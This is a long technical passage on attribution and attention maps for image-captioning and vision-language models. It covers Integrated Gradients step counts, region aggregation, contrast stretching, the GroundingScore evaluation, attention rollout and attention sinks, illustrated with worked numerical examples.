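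Averaging over several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposed expected gradients, which draws its baselines from a set of real images, so no colour always gets zero attribution. The map then shows why "sofa" is more likely for this photograph than for typical ones in the set. If most of those photographs contain sofas, there will be little difference to explain.

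No baseline suits every photograph. Blur is a reasonable first choice for captions because it keeps the colours of the scene and matches the test that picks out image-dependent words. Repeating the computation with a black or grey baseline shows which parts of the map depend on the baseline.

### How many steps are enough

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applied IG to a current type of model, Qwen2.5-VL. It used Captum's layer version of IG at the first block of the language model. The score was the logit of the predicted next token. The baseline combined a black image with padding tokens in place of the user's text, and left the template tokens and the attention mask unchanged. The integral used 8 steps.

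The model had to rate how concrete the word "nature" is, from 1 to 5. The paper reports the share of total absolute attribution that fell on image tokens. This share was 0.2% with a white image, 4.5% with random noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% with two real photographs. The paper concludes that the model relied more on the image when it was a real photograph.

Two details complicate the comparison. The predicted token was "3" with the white and noise images and "5" with the photographs, so the shares are fractions of different scores. Captum also by default attaches the method to a block's output, although the paper's formula is written for token embeddings. By that point, one round of attention has already passed information from image tokens to the text tokens after them, so some of the image's influence may be attributed to the text.

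Eight steps is a small number by the standards of earlier work. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Captum's default is 50. Other researchers have measured the effect of the step count directly:

| Source | Network | Steps |
|---|---|---|
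| *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) | AlexNet, an image classifier | 128 found sufficient |
| *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) | Falcon, Llama and Mistral language models | About 500 |
| The same study | A Qwen language model | 1,000, after slower convergence |
| *XU-RS* (2026) | A language model | 512 for 123 baselines, 2,048 for the other 5 |
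| *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) | An image network | Error in the total below 1% at 8 |

The last row shows that 8 steps can be enough for some networks. Whether they are depends on how abruptly the slopes change along the path. Suppose the sofa score saturates sooner, as in min(1, 5a + 5b). The slopes are then 5 until α reaches 0.1 and 0 afterwards. The correct total is still 1, but a coarse sum can miss it badly:

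| Points | Total for min(1, a + b) | Total for min(1, 5a + 5b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 midpoints | 1 | 0 |
| 8 midpoints | 1 | 1.25 |
| 8 Gauss–Legendre points | 1 | 0.51 |
| 50 midpoints | 1 | 1 |

Captum's default rule, Gauss–Legendre, spaces and weights the points unevenly. It is very accurate for smooth functions but has no special advantage when a slope drops suddenly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a simple sum and places the points to minimize it. The bound grows with how fast the slope changes and with the square of the gap between points. For the second function, most of the points should therefore lie near the baseline.

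The first test is completeness. Captum can return the difference between the total of the attributions and F(x) − F(x′), called the convergence delta. This delta must be judged relative to the score difference. An error of 0.1 is small for "sofa", where the score difference is 3.0, but large for "on", where it is 0.2. The appendix on the Qwen2.5-VL setup states that IG satisfies completeness but gives no convergence delta. Completeness holds for the exact integral, and a sum of 8 steps may be far from it. A finer calculation might still show the rise from 0.2% to 7.8%, which is large, but might not show the difference between 7.8% and 9.9%.

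A small delta doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate either. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error equals the numerical error in the integral for the total. Errors in individual attributions can therefore cancel. For the score a² − b² + 1.5c, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), a single step at the input gives attributions of 2, −2 and 1.5, which add up to the correct total of 1.5. The exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1.5, so c should rank first, but the one-step result puts a first. It is safer to double the number of steps and check that both the total and the ranking of the regions stay the same.

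Sometimes the delta stays large no matter how many steps are used. Captum's layer version runs the model on the real input and replaces only the chosen layer's values with blended ones, so anything that reaches the word without passing through that layer keeps its real value at every step. In Qwen3-VL, for example, DeepStack also adds image features at later layers, so attributions at the input tokens won't add up to the full difference between the photograph and the baseline. Choosing a different layer or blending the pixels themselves fixes this.

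More steps take longer, but the time is often manageable. *Jacobian Scopes* measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on a short text example, using a single workstation graphics card. At that rate, 500 steps would take about 48 seconds per word. A captioner with hundreds of visual tokens would be slower, but computing maps only for words that depend on the image would save time.

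A finer sum doesn't help if the path passes through misleading inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* applied IG to text models with an all-zero baseline and found that very large gradients near the baseline dominated the result. These gradients fell mostly on the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks. One test replaced the top-ranked tokens with padding and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the summary score was 0.77 for IG and 1.32 for multiplying the input by its gradient. The two methods were nearly equal for the Qwen and Gemma models. The test used only 20 steps for IG, so a coarse sum may explain part of its weakness.

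*GrAInS* (2025), however, used attributions to pick tokens for steering language models and vision-language models, and found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. For captions, the problem near the baseline should be milder if only the image changes, because the instruction and the preceding words keep their real values, so the input is never close to empty. Plotting gradient size against α would show whether a few points near the baseline account for most of the map.

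## Turning scores into a map of regions

IG produces hundreds of thousands of scores for a single word when it is applied to pixels, but most readers want to know how much the dog, the sofa and the background each mattered. Published maps therefore often combine the scores within regions. Both the choice of regions and the method of combining scores can change which region ranks highest.

### Why group the scores at all

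One reason to group pixels into regions is that totals are more reliable than single-pixel scores. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) tested IG on invented functions of two pixels. Each function equals 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and takes random values between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a grid. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, yet for some functions IG gave one of them a score of zero. IG adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the image, so the split between the pixels depends on how the function behaves far from the image. The total doesn't depend on the function's behavior along the way, because completeness makes it equal to the difference between the function's values at the image and at the baseline.

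Grouping also lets positive and negative scores cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues found both positive and negative pixel scores when they explained the class "cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The scores' total was positive inside the cat's box and negative inside the dog's.

A third reason is that most of the attribution in a pixel map is too faint to see, whereas a regional total includes it. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that about 150,000 of an image's million or so pixels were needed to account for 80% of the attribution, but an ordinary display made only about 500 of them visible. In a photograph of a fireboat, the top 500 pixels held 7.7% of the total attribution.

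### Boxes, patches, superpixels and segments

Two of the four common kinds of region are superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and segments, which are larger pieces that a program cuts out along visible edges.

| Region | Overlap | Size | Fit to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector boxes | Frequent, and one box can contain another | From a small detail to most of the image | One or more per detected object, plus whatever else is in the rectangle |
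| Patches | None | All equal | None, since the grid ignores the picture |
| Superpixels | None | Small and fairly even | Follow edges, with many per object |
| Segments | None within one segmentation | Very uneven | Often close, but can split an object or merge two |

Regions can also come from the model itself, by factorising its activations.

Overlap between boxes matters most for pixel scores. Suppose the attributions for "dog" add up to 4.0, with 3.0 on the dog, 0.8 on the visible part of the sofa and 0.2 on the background. The dog is lying on the sofa, so the sofa's box also contains the dog. The sofa's box therefore gets 3.8 and the dog's box gets 3.0, which ranks the sofa first for the word "dog".

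Dividing each region's score by its area corrects this. If the dog's box covers 20% of the image and the sofa's box 60%, the dog gets 0.15 per percent of area and the sofa about 0.06. But dividing by area favours tiny regions. A box around the dog's collar that scores 0.5 and covers 1% of the image would rank above both.

When the captioner takes boxes as its input and IG scores their features, near-duplicate boxes can divide the credit, although no score is counted twice. If three boxes around the dog get 0.2 each and a single sofa box gets 0.3, the sofa box ranks first even though the dog has twice as much credit in total.

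XRAI deliberately uses overlapping segments. It segments the image six times at different scales, so that the result doesn't depend on one segmentation, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include its edges. It then builds the map by repeatedly adding the segment with the most IG attribution per unit of area. On ImageNet photographs with known object outlines, it scored 0.836 for matching the outlines, compared with 0.729 for pixel-level IG with the same black and white baselines. Segments that follow edges have an advantage on such a test, whichever parts of the image the model relied on. XRAI also did better when Kapishnikov and colleagues restored the top-ranked areas of a blurred image and measured how well the classifier recovered, although Grad-CAM, another region-like method, did about as well on this test. Both tests used image classifiers. For captions, *PIC-XAI* also proposes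 segments, and it gives several objects of the same category in one picture as an example of what makes captions hard to explain.

Patches remain convenient for models that already work with them. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) added up patch scores inside hand-drawn object boxes. They widened each box by one patch on every side because the attribution often spilled over an object's boundary. For a dog on a sofa, that margin would also include some of the sofa.

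### The recipe of the Meshed-Memory Transformer

An influential early recipe for captions comes from Cornia, Stefanini and colleagues (2019), in *Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning*. Their captioner, also called the M² Transformer, takes up to 50 detector boxes, each described by 2,048 numbers, or channels. For each word, the recipe has four steps:

1. Compute an IG score for every channel of every box, up to 102,400 scores in all.
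2. Average the scores over the channels, which leaves one score per box.
3. Divide each box's score by the sum over all boxes.
4. Stretch the contrast, so that the scores run from 0 to 1.

The paper outlines the top box for each word in red and concludes from example pictures that the captioner grounds words correctly, even for small objects. It does not measure how often the grounding is correct.

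### What averaging hides

Suppose there are two boxes with three channels each:

| | Channel scores | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | +0.6, −0.5, +0.1 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Region B | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The signed average ranks B first, while the absolute average ranks A first. With only two regions, contrast stretching then gives the top-ranked region 1 and the other 0, so the two maps are exact opposites.

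The signed average measures a region's net contribution, so it doesn't show that A contains strong evidence both for and against the word. The absolute average shows that A's evidence is strong, but it can't distinguish a region that supports the word from one that opposes it.

Another advantage of the signed average for box features is that it doesn't depend on how the features are written down. Suppose the score is 0.6x₁ − 0.5x₂, both channels equal 1, and the baseline is zero. The attributions are then 0.6 and −0.5. We can store the same information as the average of the two channels, u = 1, and their difference, v = 0. The score becomes 0.1u + 0.55v, and the attributions are 0.1 and 0. The signed total is 0.1 in both cases, but the absolute total drops from 1.1 to 0.1. Nobody chose the 2,048 channels to have particular meanings, so an absolute total partly reflects how training happened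 to divide information among them.

Pixels are different because their colour channels have a fixed meaning, and taking absolute values of their scores is common. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a widely used procedure that takes absolute values, adds them over the three colours, caps the largest scores at the 99th percentile and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for image classifiers, also takes absolute values before stretching every map. Captum's plotting code can show positive, negative, absolute or all scores, so two people can draw different pictures from the same numbers.

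Sundararajan and colleagues warn in their paper on visualization that ignoring the sign of the scores can make the maps of two very different networks look alike. They recommend first showing both signs in different colours. Negative scores that only sit beside positive ones along an edge can then be hidden, but a whole object with a negative score should stay visible.

How negative scores are handled can determine whether an experiment finds a significant effect. Shankar and colleagues used a method related to IG on four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They tested whether "the boy will eat" already shifts attribution to a cake before the word "cake" appears, as it shifts people's gaze. The effect was statistically significant in all four models when they discarded negative scores, in three when they raised all scores so that the lowest became zero,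 in two when they applied a softmax, and in none when they used the raw signed scores.

They conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task. That may be right, but they also preferred the treatment that worked best, so the agreement with human gaze is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the treatment in advance. It is also somewhat unclear what the treatment was, because the main text describes removing negative scores patch by patch before adding up each box, whereas the formula in the appendix removes only negative box totals. If region A's three scores belonged to patches, its total would be 0.7 under the first version and 0.2 under the second.

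### How a weak map comes to look decisive

In its simplest form, contrast stretching replaces each score s with

(s − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores on the map. The table applies this to invented scores for two words, whose totals match the second captioner's log-likelihood ratios of 3.0 for "sofa" and 0.2 for "on".

| Region | "Sofa" | Stretched | "On" | Stretched |
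|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Sofa | 2.2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The map for "on" now has a region at full brightness and another at zero, like the map for "sofa", although the image supports "on" only a fifteenth as much. The dog scored 0.01 higher than the sofa for "on", and a different baseline or a few more integration steps could reverse that order. The background also appears to have contributed nothing to either word, but its scores were positive.

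Dividing by the sum beforehand, as in the recipe's third step, doesn't help. It discards the size of the total, and if the sum is positive, the stretched map is the same with or without the division. If the sum is negative, the division reverses the order of the scores. For example, scores of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 add up to −0.2, and dividing by that gives −1, 2.5 and −0.5, so the region that lowered the word's score most becomes the brightest. By completeness, the sum is negative whenever the word scores lower with the real image than with the baseline. The published recipe doesn't mention a safeguard, so anyone reusing it should check the sign of the total first.

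Extreme scores cause a different distortion. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes images in which one very low value brightens nearly everything else. For example, scores of −5, 0, 0.2 and 1 become 0, 0.83, 0.87 and 1. A single very high score makes the rest look black. Clipping the extremes before stretching reduces both problems, but it makes all the clipped regions look equal.

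How much to clip depends partly on what the viewer needs. Sundararajan and colleagues showed five eye specialists a clipped and an unclipped map of the same IG scores for each of 87 retinal images. The specialists preferred the unclipped maps about two to one because the clipped ones more often highlighted irrelevant features, even though the unclipped maps more often missed important ones. In a second comparison, on 51 images, they preferred outlines of the important areas to the clipped maps, again about two to one. The experiment did not test whether the maps improved diagnoses.

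For captions, the simplest fix is to use one scale for all the words. In the running example, the largest regional score is 3.0, for the dog region and the word "dog". Dividing every score in the caption by 3.0 gives "sofa" a clear peak of 0.73, while no region exceeds 0.03 for "on". Printing each word's total beside its map also alerts readers when the scores are small. To compare many images, one can set the scale from all their maps together, as *Feature Accentuation* (2024) does with percentiles.

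### The 2022 study and its GroundingScore

In their 2022 study, Cornia and colleagues replaced informal inspection of such maps with a measurement. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its captioners are small and predate those built on large language models, but it remains the fullest test of regional IG maps for captions.

The study trained three captioners. The first is a standard three-layer Transformer. The second, SMArT, has two layers and adds learned memory vectors to the encoder. These vectors can hold general knowledge that isn't in the picture. The third, the M² Transformer, has three layers, uses the same kind of memory and lets the decoder draw on every encoder layer. Each captioner has a box version and a patch version, which divides the image into 49 patches.

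The study calls its measure of similarity between each noun and the top box's label the GroundingScore. It uses GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from which words occur together in text, so "sofa" and "couch" count as similar. A time margin δ allows the right box to come up to δ words early:

GroundingScore(δ) = average over nouns wₜ of the highest sim(wₜ, c_τ) for τ from t − δ to t

where c_τ is the label of the top box at word τ. (The printed formula has a sum and a misprint in the time window, but the percentages in the paper's examples require an average.)

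Suppose the top box is the dog at the word "dog", the sofa at the second "a", and the dog again at "sofa". If "dog" and "sofa" have a similarity of 0.4, the score at margin 0 is (1 + 0.4) / 2, or 70%. At margin 1, "sofa" can use the box from the preceding word, and the score rises to 100%. The same happens in one of the study's captions, where the top box shows the skis one word before "skis" and the score rises from 88.8% to 100%. Another caption contains the word "city" when the top box shows only a building, and its score doesn't reach 100% at any margin.

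The study interprets a high score at margin 0 as good timing, and a score that becomes high only at larger margins as a sign that the captioner attended to the region earlier and retained the information. The table gives the box versions' scores, in percent, on the 5,000 COCO validation images at margin 0 and at margin ∞, which allows any earlier word.

| Captioner | Saliency, δ = 0 | Saliency, δ = ∞ | Guided backprop., δ = 0 | Guided backprop., δ = ∞ | IG, δ = 0 | IG, δ = ∞ |
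|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75.15 | 81.20 | 67.42 | 80.78 | 79.26 | 85.78 |
| SMArT | 80.37 | 86.36 | 72.23 | 83.51 | 81.30 | 88.12 |
| M² Transformer | 80.68 | 86.45 | 71.43 | 83.28 | 75.16 | 85.20 |

At margin 0, M² is the best grounded of the three captioners with saliency, 5.5 points ahead of the standard Transformer, but the worst with IG, 4.1 points behind it. The captioners, images and boxes are the same, so the attribution method alone changes the ranking.

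Cornia and colleagues nevertheless write that both SMArT and M² "perform favorably" compared with the standard Transformer, and that this confirms the value of memory and of the extra decoder connections. All three attribution methods support the comparison for SMArT. For M², saliency and guided backpropagation support it, but under IG, M² scores below the standard Transformer at every margin on both the validation and the test images. They don't discuss this reversal or report the number of integration steps, so numerical error could be part of the explanation.

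Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The study's conclusion that patches lead to hallucination and wrong locations rather than bad timing has a similar problem. The patch versions scored lower at margin 0, even though their captions matched human ones slightly better on the validation images. The study bases its conclusion on a smaller gap between margin 0 and margin ∞ with patches. The gap shrank with saliency, from about 6 points to less than 2. But with IG it grew for all three captioners, for example from 6.5 to 11.9 points for the standard Transformer, which would suggest worse timing.

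The study repeated the test on more than 21,000 simulated indoor images seen from a robot's point of view. With IG at margin 0, M² scored highest at 79.52, compared with 79.42 for SMArT and 76.91 for the standard Transformer. The paper reports that none of the attribution methods showed a loss of grounding on these images. But the IG scores of SMArT and the standard Transformer were about 2 points lower than on COCO.

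### What similarity to a label can show

A low GroundingScore is useful for finding captions to inspect, as the "city" example shows. A high score is harder to interpret because the study gives no score for a box picked at random. Objects in one photograph tend to have related names, such as "oven", "sink" and "plate" in a kitchen, and related words have similar vectors. All 18 COCO validation scores at margin 0 lie between 67% and 82%, but some unknown part of that comes from choosing any box in the right scene. Larger margins increase the part due to chance, because a noun late in the caption gets more chances to match.

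Word similarity can also give high scores to some serious errors. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so a captioner that focuses on a dog and writes "cat" can still score well. If the detector mislabels the dog as a cat, the same captioner gets the maximum score. The box versions have a further advantage because their input comes from the same detector that labels the boxes.

The score also depends only on which box ranks highest. A map that gives three boxes 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 counts the same as one that gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Contrast stretching therefore leaves the score unchanged, but switching from signed to absolute values can change it. The study doesn't state which it used when combining scores.

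The GroundingScore measures the captioner and the attribution method together. If a captioner relies on the dog to write "sofa", an inaccurate map that highlights the sofa will score higher than an accurate one. M²'s low IG score could therefore come from a weakly grounded captioner or a poor IG calculation. Telling these apart would require hiding the top boxes and measuring how far the word's probability falls.

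## Making and reading an attention map

Attention weights are easier to obtain than Integrated Gradients because the model already computes them as it generates a caption, and they don't require a baseline. In early captioners, they also gave one obvious map per word. Newer models produce over a thousand sets of weights for each word, and researchers disagree about how much any of them explains.

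### One layer, one map

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built a captioner whose encoder turned a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 feature vectors, arranged in a 14 by 14 grid. Before each word, a small network scored every vector using the decoder's memory of the words so far. A softmax turned the scores into weights that add up to 1. In the "soft" version of the model, the decoder then received the weighted average of the vectors. In the "hard" version, it received a single vector, drawn at random according to the weights.

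To draw the map for a word, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid of weights 16 times in each direction and smoothed it with a Gaussian filter. The map's 50,176 pixels come from only 196 numbers, so fine detail in its outline is not meaningful. Neighbouring feature vectors also depend on heavily overlapping areas of the photograph.

The paper shows example maps that match human intuition well and uses others to examine mistakes, such as the caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand". It doesn't measure how often the maps match intuition.

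Even in this simple design, the map leaves out part of the image's influence. The decoder's starting state was computed from the average of all 196 vectors, and each word's probability depended on the decoder's memory and the preceding word as well as on the weighted average. A dog could therefore affect the word "sofa" without receiving any weight at that step. The soft version also multiplied the weighted average by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that changed from word to word. With a gate of 0.1, a weight of 0.8 on the dog counts for only 0.08, but the map still shows 0.8. A training penalty also encouraged every location to receive a total weight of about 1 over the whole caption, which may account for some of the weight on a plain wall.

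### Choosing layers and heads

Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,152 sets of weights for every token. To get a map for "sofa" from such a model:

1. Feed it "a dog on a" by teacher forcing and take the weights at the last position. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the weights at "sofa" itself belong to the next token. Fast attention code usually doesn't store the weights, and one has to switch to a slower version.
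2. Keep the weights on the visual tokens and note their total, which rescaling the map would hide.
3. Choose or combine heads and layers.
4. Arrange the result on the image grid and enlarge it.

The usual shortcut for the third step is to average over heads, but the average may not describe any individual head. For example, if one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the dog and 0.1 on the sofa, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each.

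The choice of layer can matter even more. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a model three prompts about the same café photograph. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same spots for all three prompts. In the middle layers, it focused on the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and on the clock for a question about the time, but spread more broadly for a request to describe the scene. Middle-layer maps may therefore be less distinct for captions than for specific questions.

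Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured the effect of layer depth using questions about small objects in large photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the visual token with the most attention lay on the object asked about for 80% of the images at the best layer, and for none of them at layer 30. They could identify the best layer because the test images came with boxes around the objects. Someone explaining a caption has no such boxes and may be tempted to pick the layer where the map for the word "dog" highlights the dog, but a map chosen that way will look convincing whatever the model relied on.

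Picking individual heads has a similar problem. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they gave to the region a prompt referred to. A median of only 49 of the top 100 heads stayed in the top 100 when they changed which tokens' attention they read (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the answer). Changing the type of question kept 55, and changing the images kept 84. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99, so chance explains little of these differences.

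Kadir and Sonntag also blocked each set of heads from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. Blocking heads found from the words of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.08 more than blocking heads found from the last prompt token. None of the last-token sets had more effect than random heads from the same layers, although their attention had ranked highest on the correct region.

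### Attention rollout

A map of a single late layer also ignores the mixing between patches in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer l, it averages the attention matrix Wₗ over the heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I:

Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so that every position keeps some of what it had. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

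Rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

An example model has two layers and three positions: a dog patch, a sofa patch and the position that produces the word. In the first layer, the sofa patch gives 0.8 of its weight to the dog patch and 0.2 to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the word position gives 0.2 of its weight to the dog patch and 0.8 to the sofa patch. A map of the second layer alone therefore shows four times as much weight on the sofa as on the dog.

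After mixing with the identity matrix, the sofa patch's first-layer weights are 0.4 on the dog and 0.6 on itself. The word position's second-layer weights are 0.1 on the dog, 0.4 on the sofa and 0.5 on itself. The dog's rollout score is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26, and the sofa's is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The dog now ranks just ahead of the sofa because the sofa patch attended mostly to the dog in the first layer.

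Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and compared the effect with the attention scores. In the final layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task, but its computation time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for an image with thousands of visual tokens.

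Rollout is calculated as if every layer keeps exactly half of what each position had, and it leaves out everything the network does outside attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout scores as a description of how attention passes information along, which can differ from how the model's hidden states change.

A more serious limitation for captions is that rollout's formula doesn't use an output score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, where rollout produces the same map for every class. Similarly, after a captioner has produced the first "a", rollout gives the same map for "dog" and "cat" as the next word, so it can't show what made one more likely than the other.

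Captioners also write from left to right, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without this restriction, but warned that under it rollout would favour the first tokens unless corrected for how many positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a model that writes text about images and found a different distortion, with large false peaks at the last two image patches. Rollout scored 43.6 for precision in locating objects, against 65.5 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. This comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method, but the false peaks are a good reason to check the corners of any rollout map.

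### From weights to contributions

How much a position adds to a head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. A weight of 0.9 on a value of size 0.01 adds 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of size 2 adds 0.2. The second position contributes about 22 times as much, although an attention map would show it as dimmer.

Multiplying each weight by the size of its value vector corrects for this, but doesn't show whether the contribution made the word more likely. A large vector can raise the probability of "sofa", lower it, or point in a direction that later layers don't use.

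Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use gradients to take both size and direction into account. They first compute the gradient of the chosen output score with respect to every attention weight, and then combine the heads of each layer as follows:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A holds a head's attention weights, ∇A holds their gradients, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. The gradient for a weight is the dot product of that position's value vector and the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. A tiny value vector therefore gives a tiny gradient, and a vector that lowers the score gives a negative gradient.

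The table shows two invented heads and their gradients for the score of "sofa".

| | Dog: weight | Dog: gradient | Dog: product | Sofa: weight | Sofa: gradient | Sofa: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average weight is 0.7 on the dog and 0.3 on the sofa. When gradients are included and the −0.5 is set to zero, the score is 0.045 for the dog and 0.2 for the sofa.

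To carry these scores through the layers, Chefer and colleagues start with an identity matrix R and update it at each layer:

R ← R + Ā × R

In a model that reads visual tokens and text as one sequence, this single rule is enough, and the row for the predicting position gives the map. For a captioner with cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues keep separate matrices for mixing among the patches, mixing among the words, and the link from patches to words. Anyone applying the method must therefore know which kind of attention each layer uses, which supports the complaint by Cafagna and colleagues about re-adaptation. However, the rules cover whole families of models and don't need rewriting for each model.

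Some independent evidence supports using gradients this way. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found many cases where a gradient-based ranking predicted the effect of a change better than the size of the weights did.

The method has limitations. It uses gradients at the actual image only, so the map can be blank when a score has levelled off, as with saliency. It discards evidence against a word, and unlike those of Integrated Gradients, its scores don't add up to a difference in the output. Chefer and colleagues tested it on VisualBERT, LXMERT and the object detector DETR, none of which generates captions. Even so, it is a better starting point for explaining a caption word than raw attention weights or rollout, because its map at least depends on which word is being explained.

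### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and question-answering models. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found that attention weights mostly did not agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights mostly would not change the prediction.

For the first question, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and found no consistent correlation. For the second, they shuffled the attention weights in trained models. They also searched for, and often found, weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. They argued that if a very different map produces the same prediction, the original map can't faithfully explain why the model made that prediction.

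In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first experiment convincing but rejected the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each text, without checking whether any single trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the model predicts only one number, so it isn't surprising that many weightings give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

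They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights on every word. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by less than 0.01. For such tasks, changing the weights gives little evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

They then gave fixed weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it classified the texts. If attention weights were arbitrary, their source shouldn't affect how well the model performs. The table shows F1 scores for two of the four datasets, one of hospital records and one of film reviews.

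| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| The original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| A model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter. On a third dataset, about anaemia, the last two rows were nearly equal.

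The model in the last row came from a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On the film reviews, one such model had clearly different attention weights and an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The alternatives found this way were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

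Jain and Wallace's main conclusion therefore still holds in a weaker form. A set of attention weights isn't the only possible account of a prediction, and it often disagrees with the effect of removing a word. But Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are far from arbitrary. They suggest that attention can give a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person, even where nobody has shown that it is faithful.

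Neither paper studied images. Their models have a single attention layer, so they resemble the captioner of Xu and colleagues more than Qwen3-VL. Each caption word also comes from a vocabulary of many thousands, so very different attention weights are less likely to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the most open-ended task in Jain and Wallace's study was indeed the hardest to manipulate by shuffling the weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

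### Attention sinks

In current captioners, the brightest spot on an attention map may be an attention sink, which is unrelated to the word being generated. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token can receive the most attention in 98% of the heads of widely used language models. A common explanation is that a head's softmax weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

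Visual tokens can become sinks too. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in ten vision-language models in October 2026. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the box around the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. The table shows their results for eight of the models. The share is for the layer where sinks were strongest, excluding the first quarter of the layers. The last two columns show what happened when they removed the sinks.

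| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Most-attended token in the box, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% → 41% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.65 |
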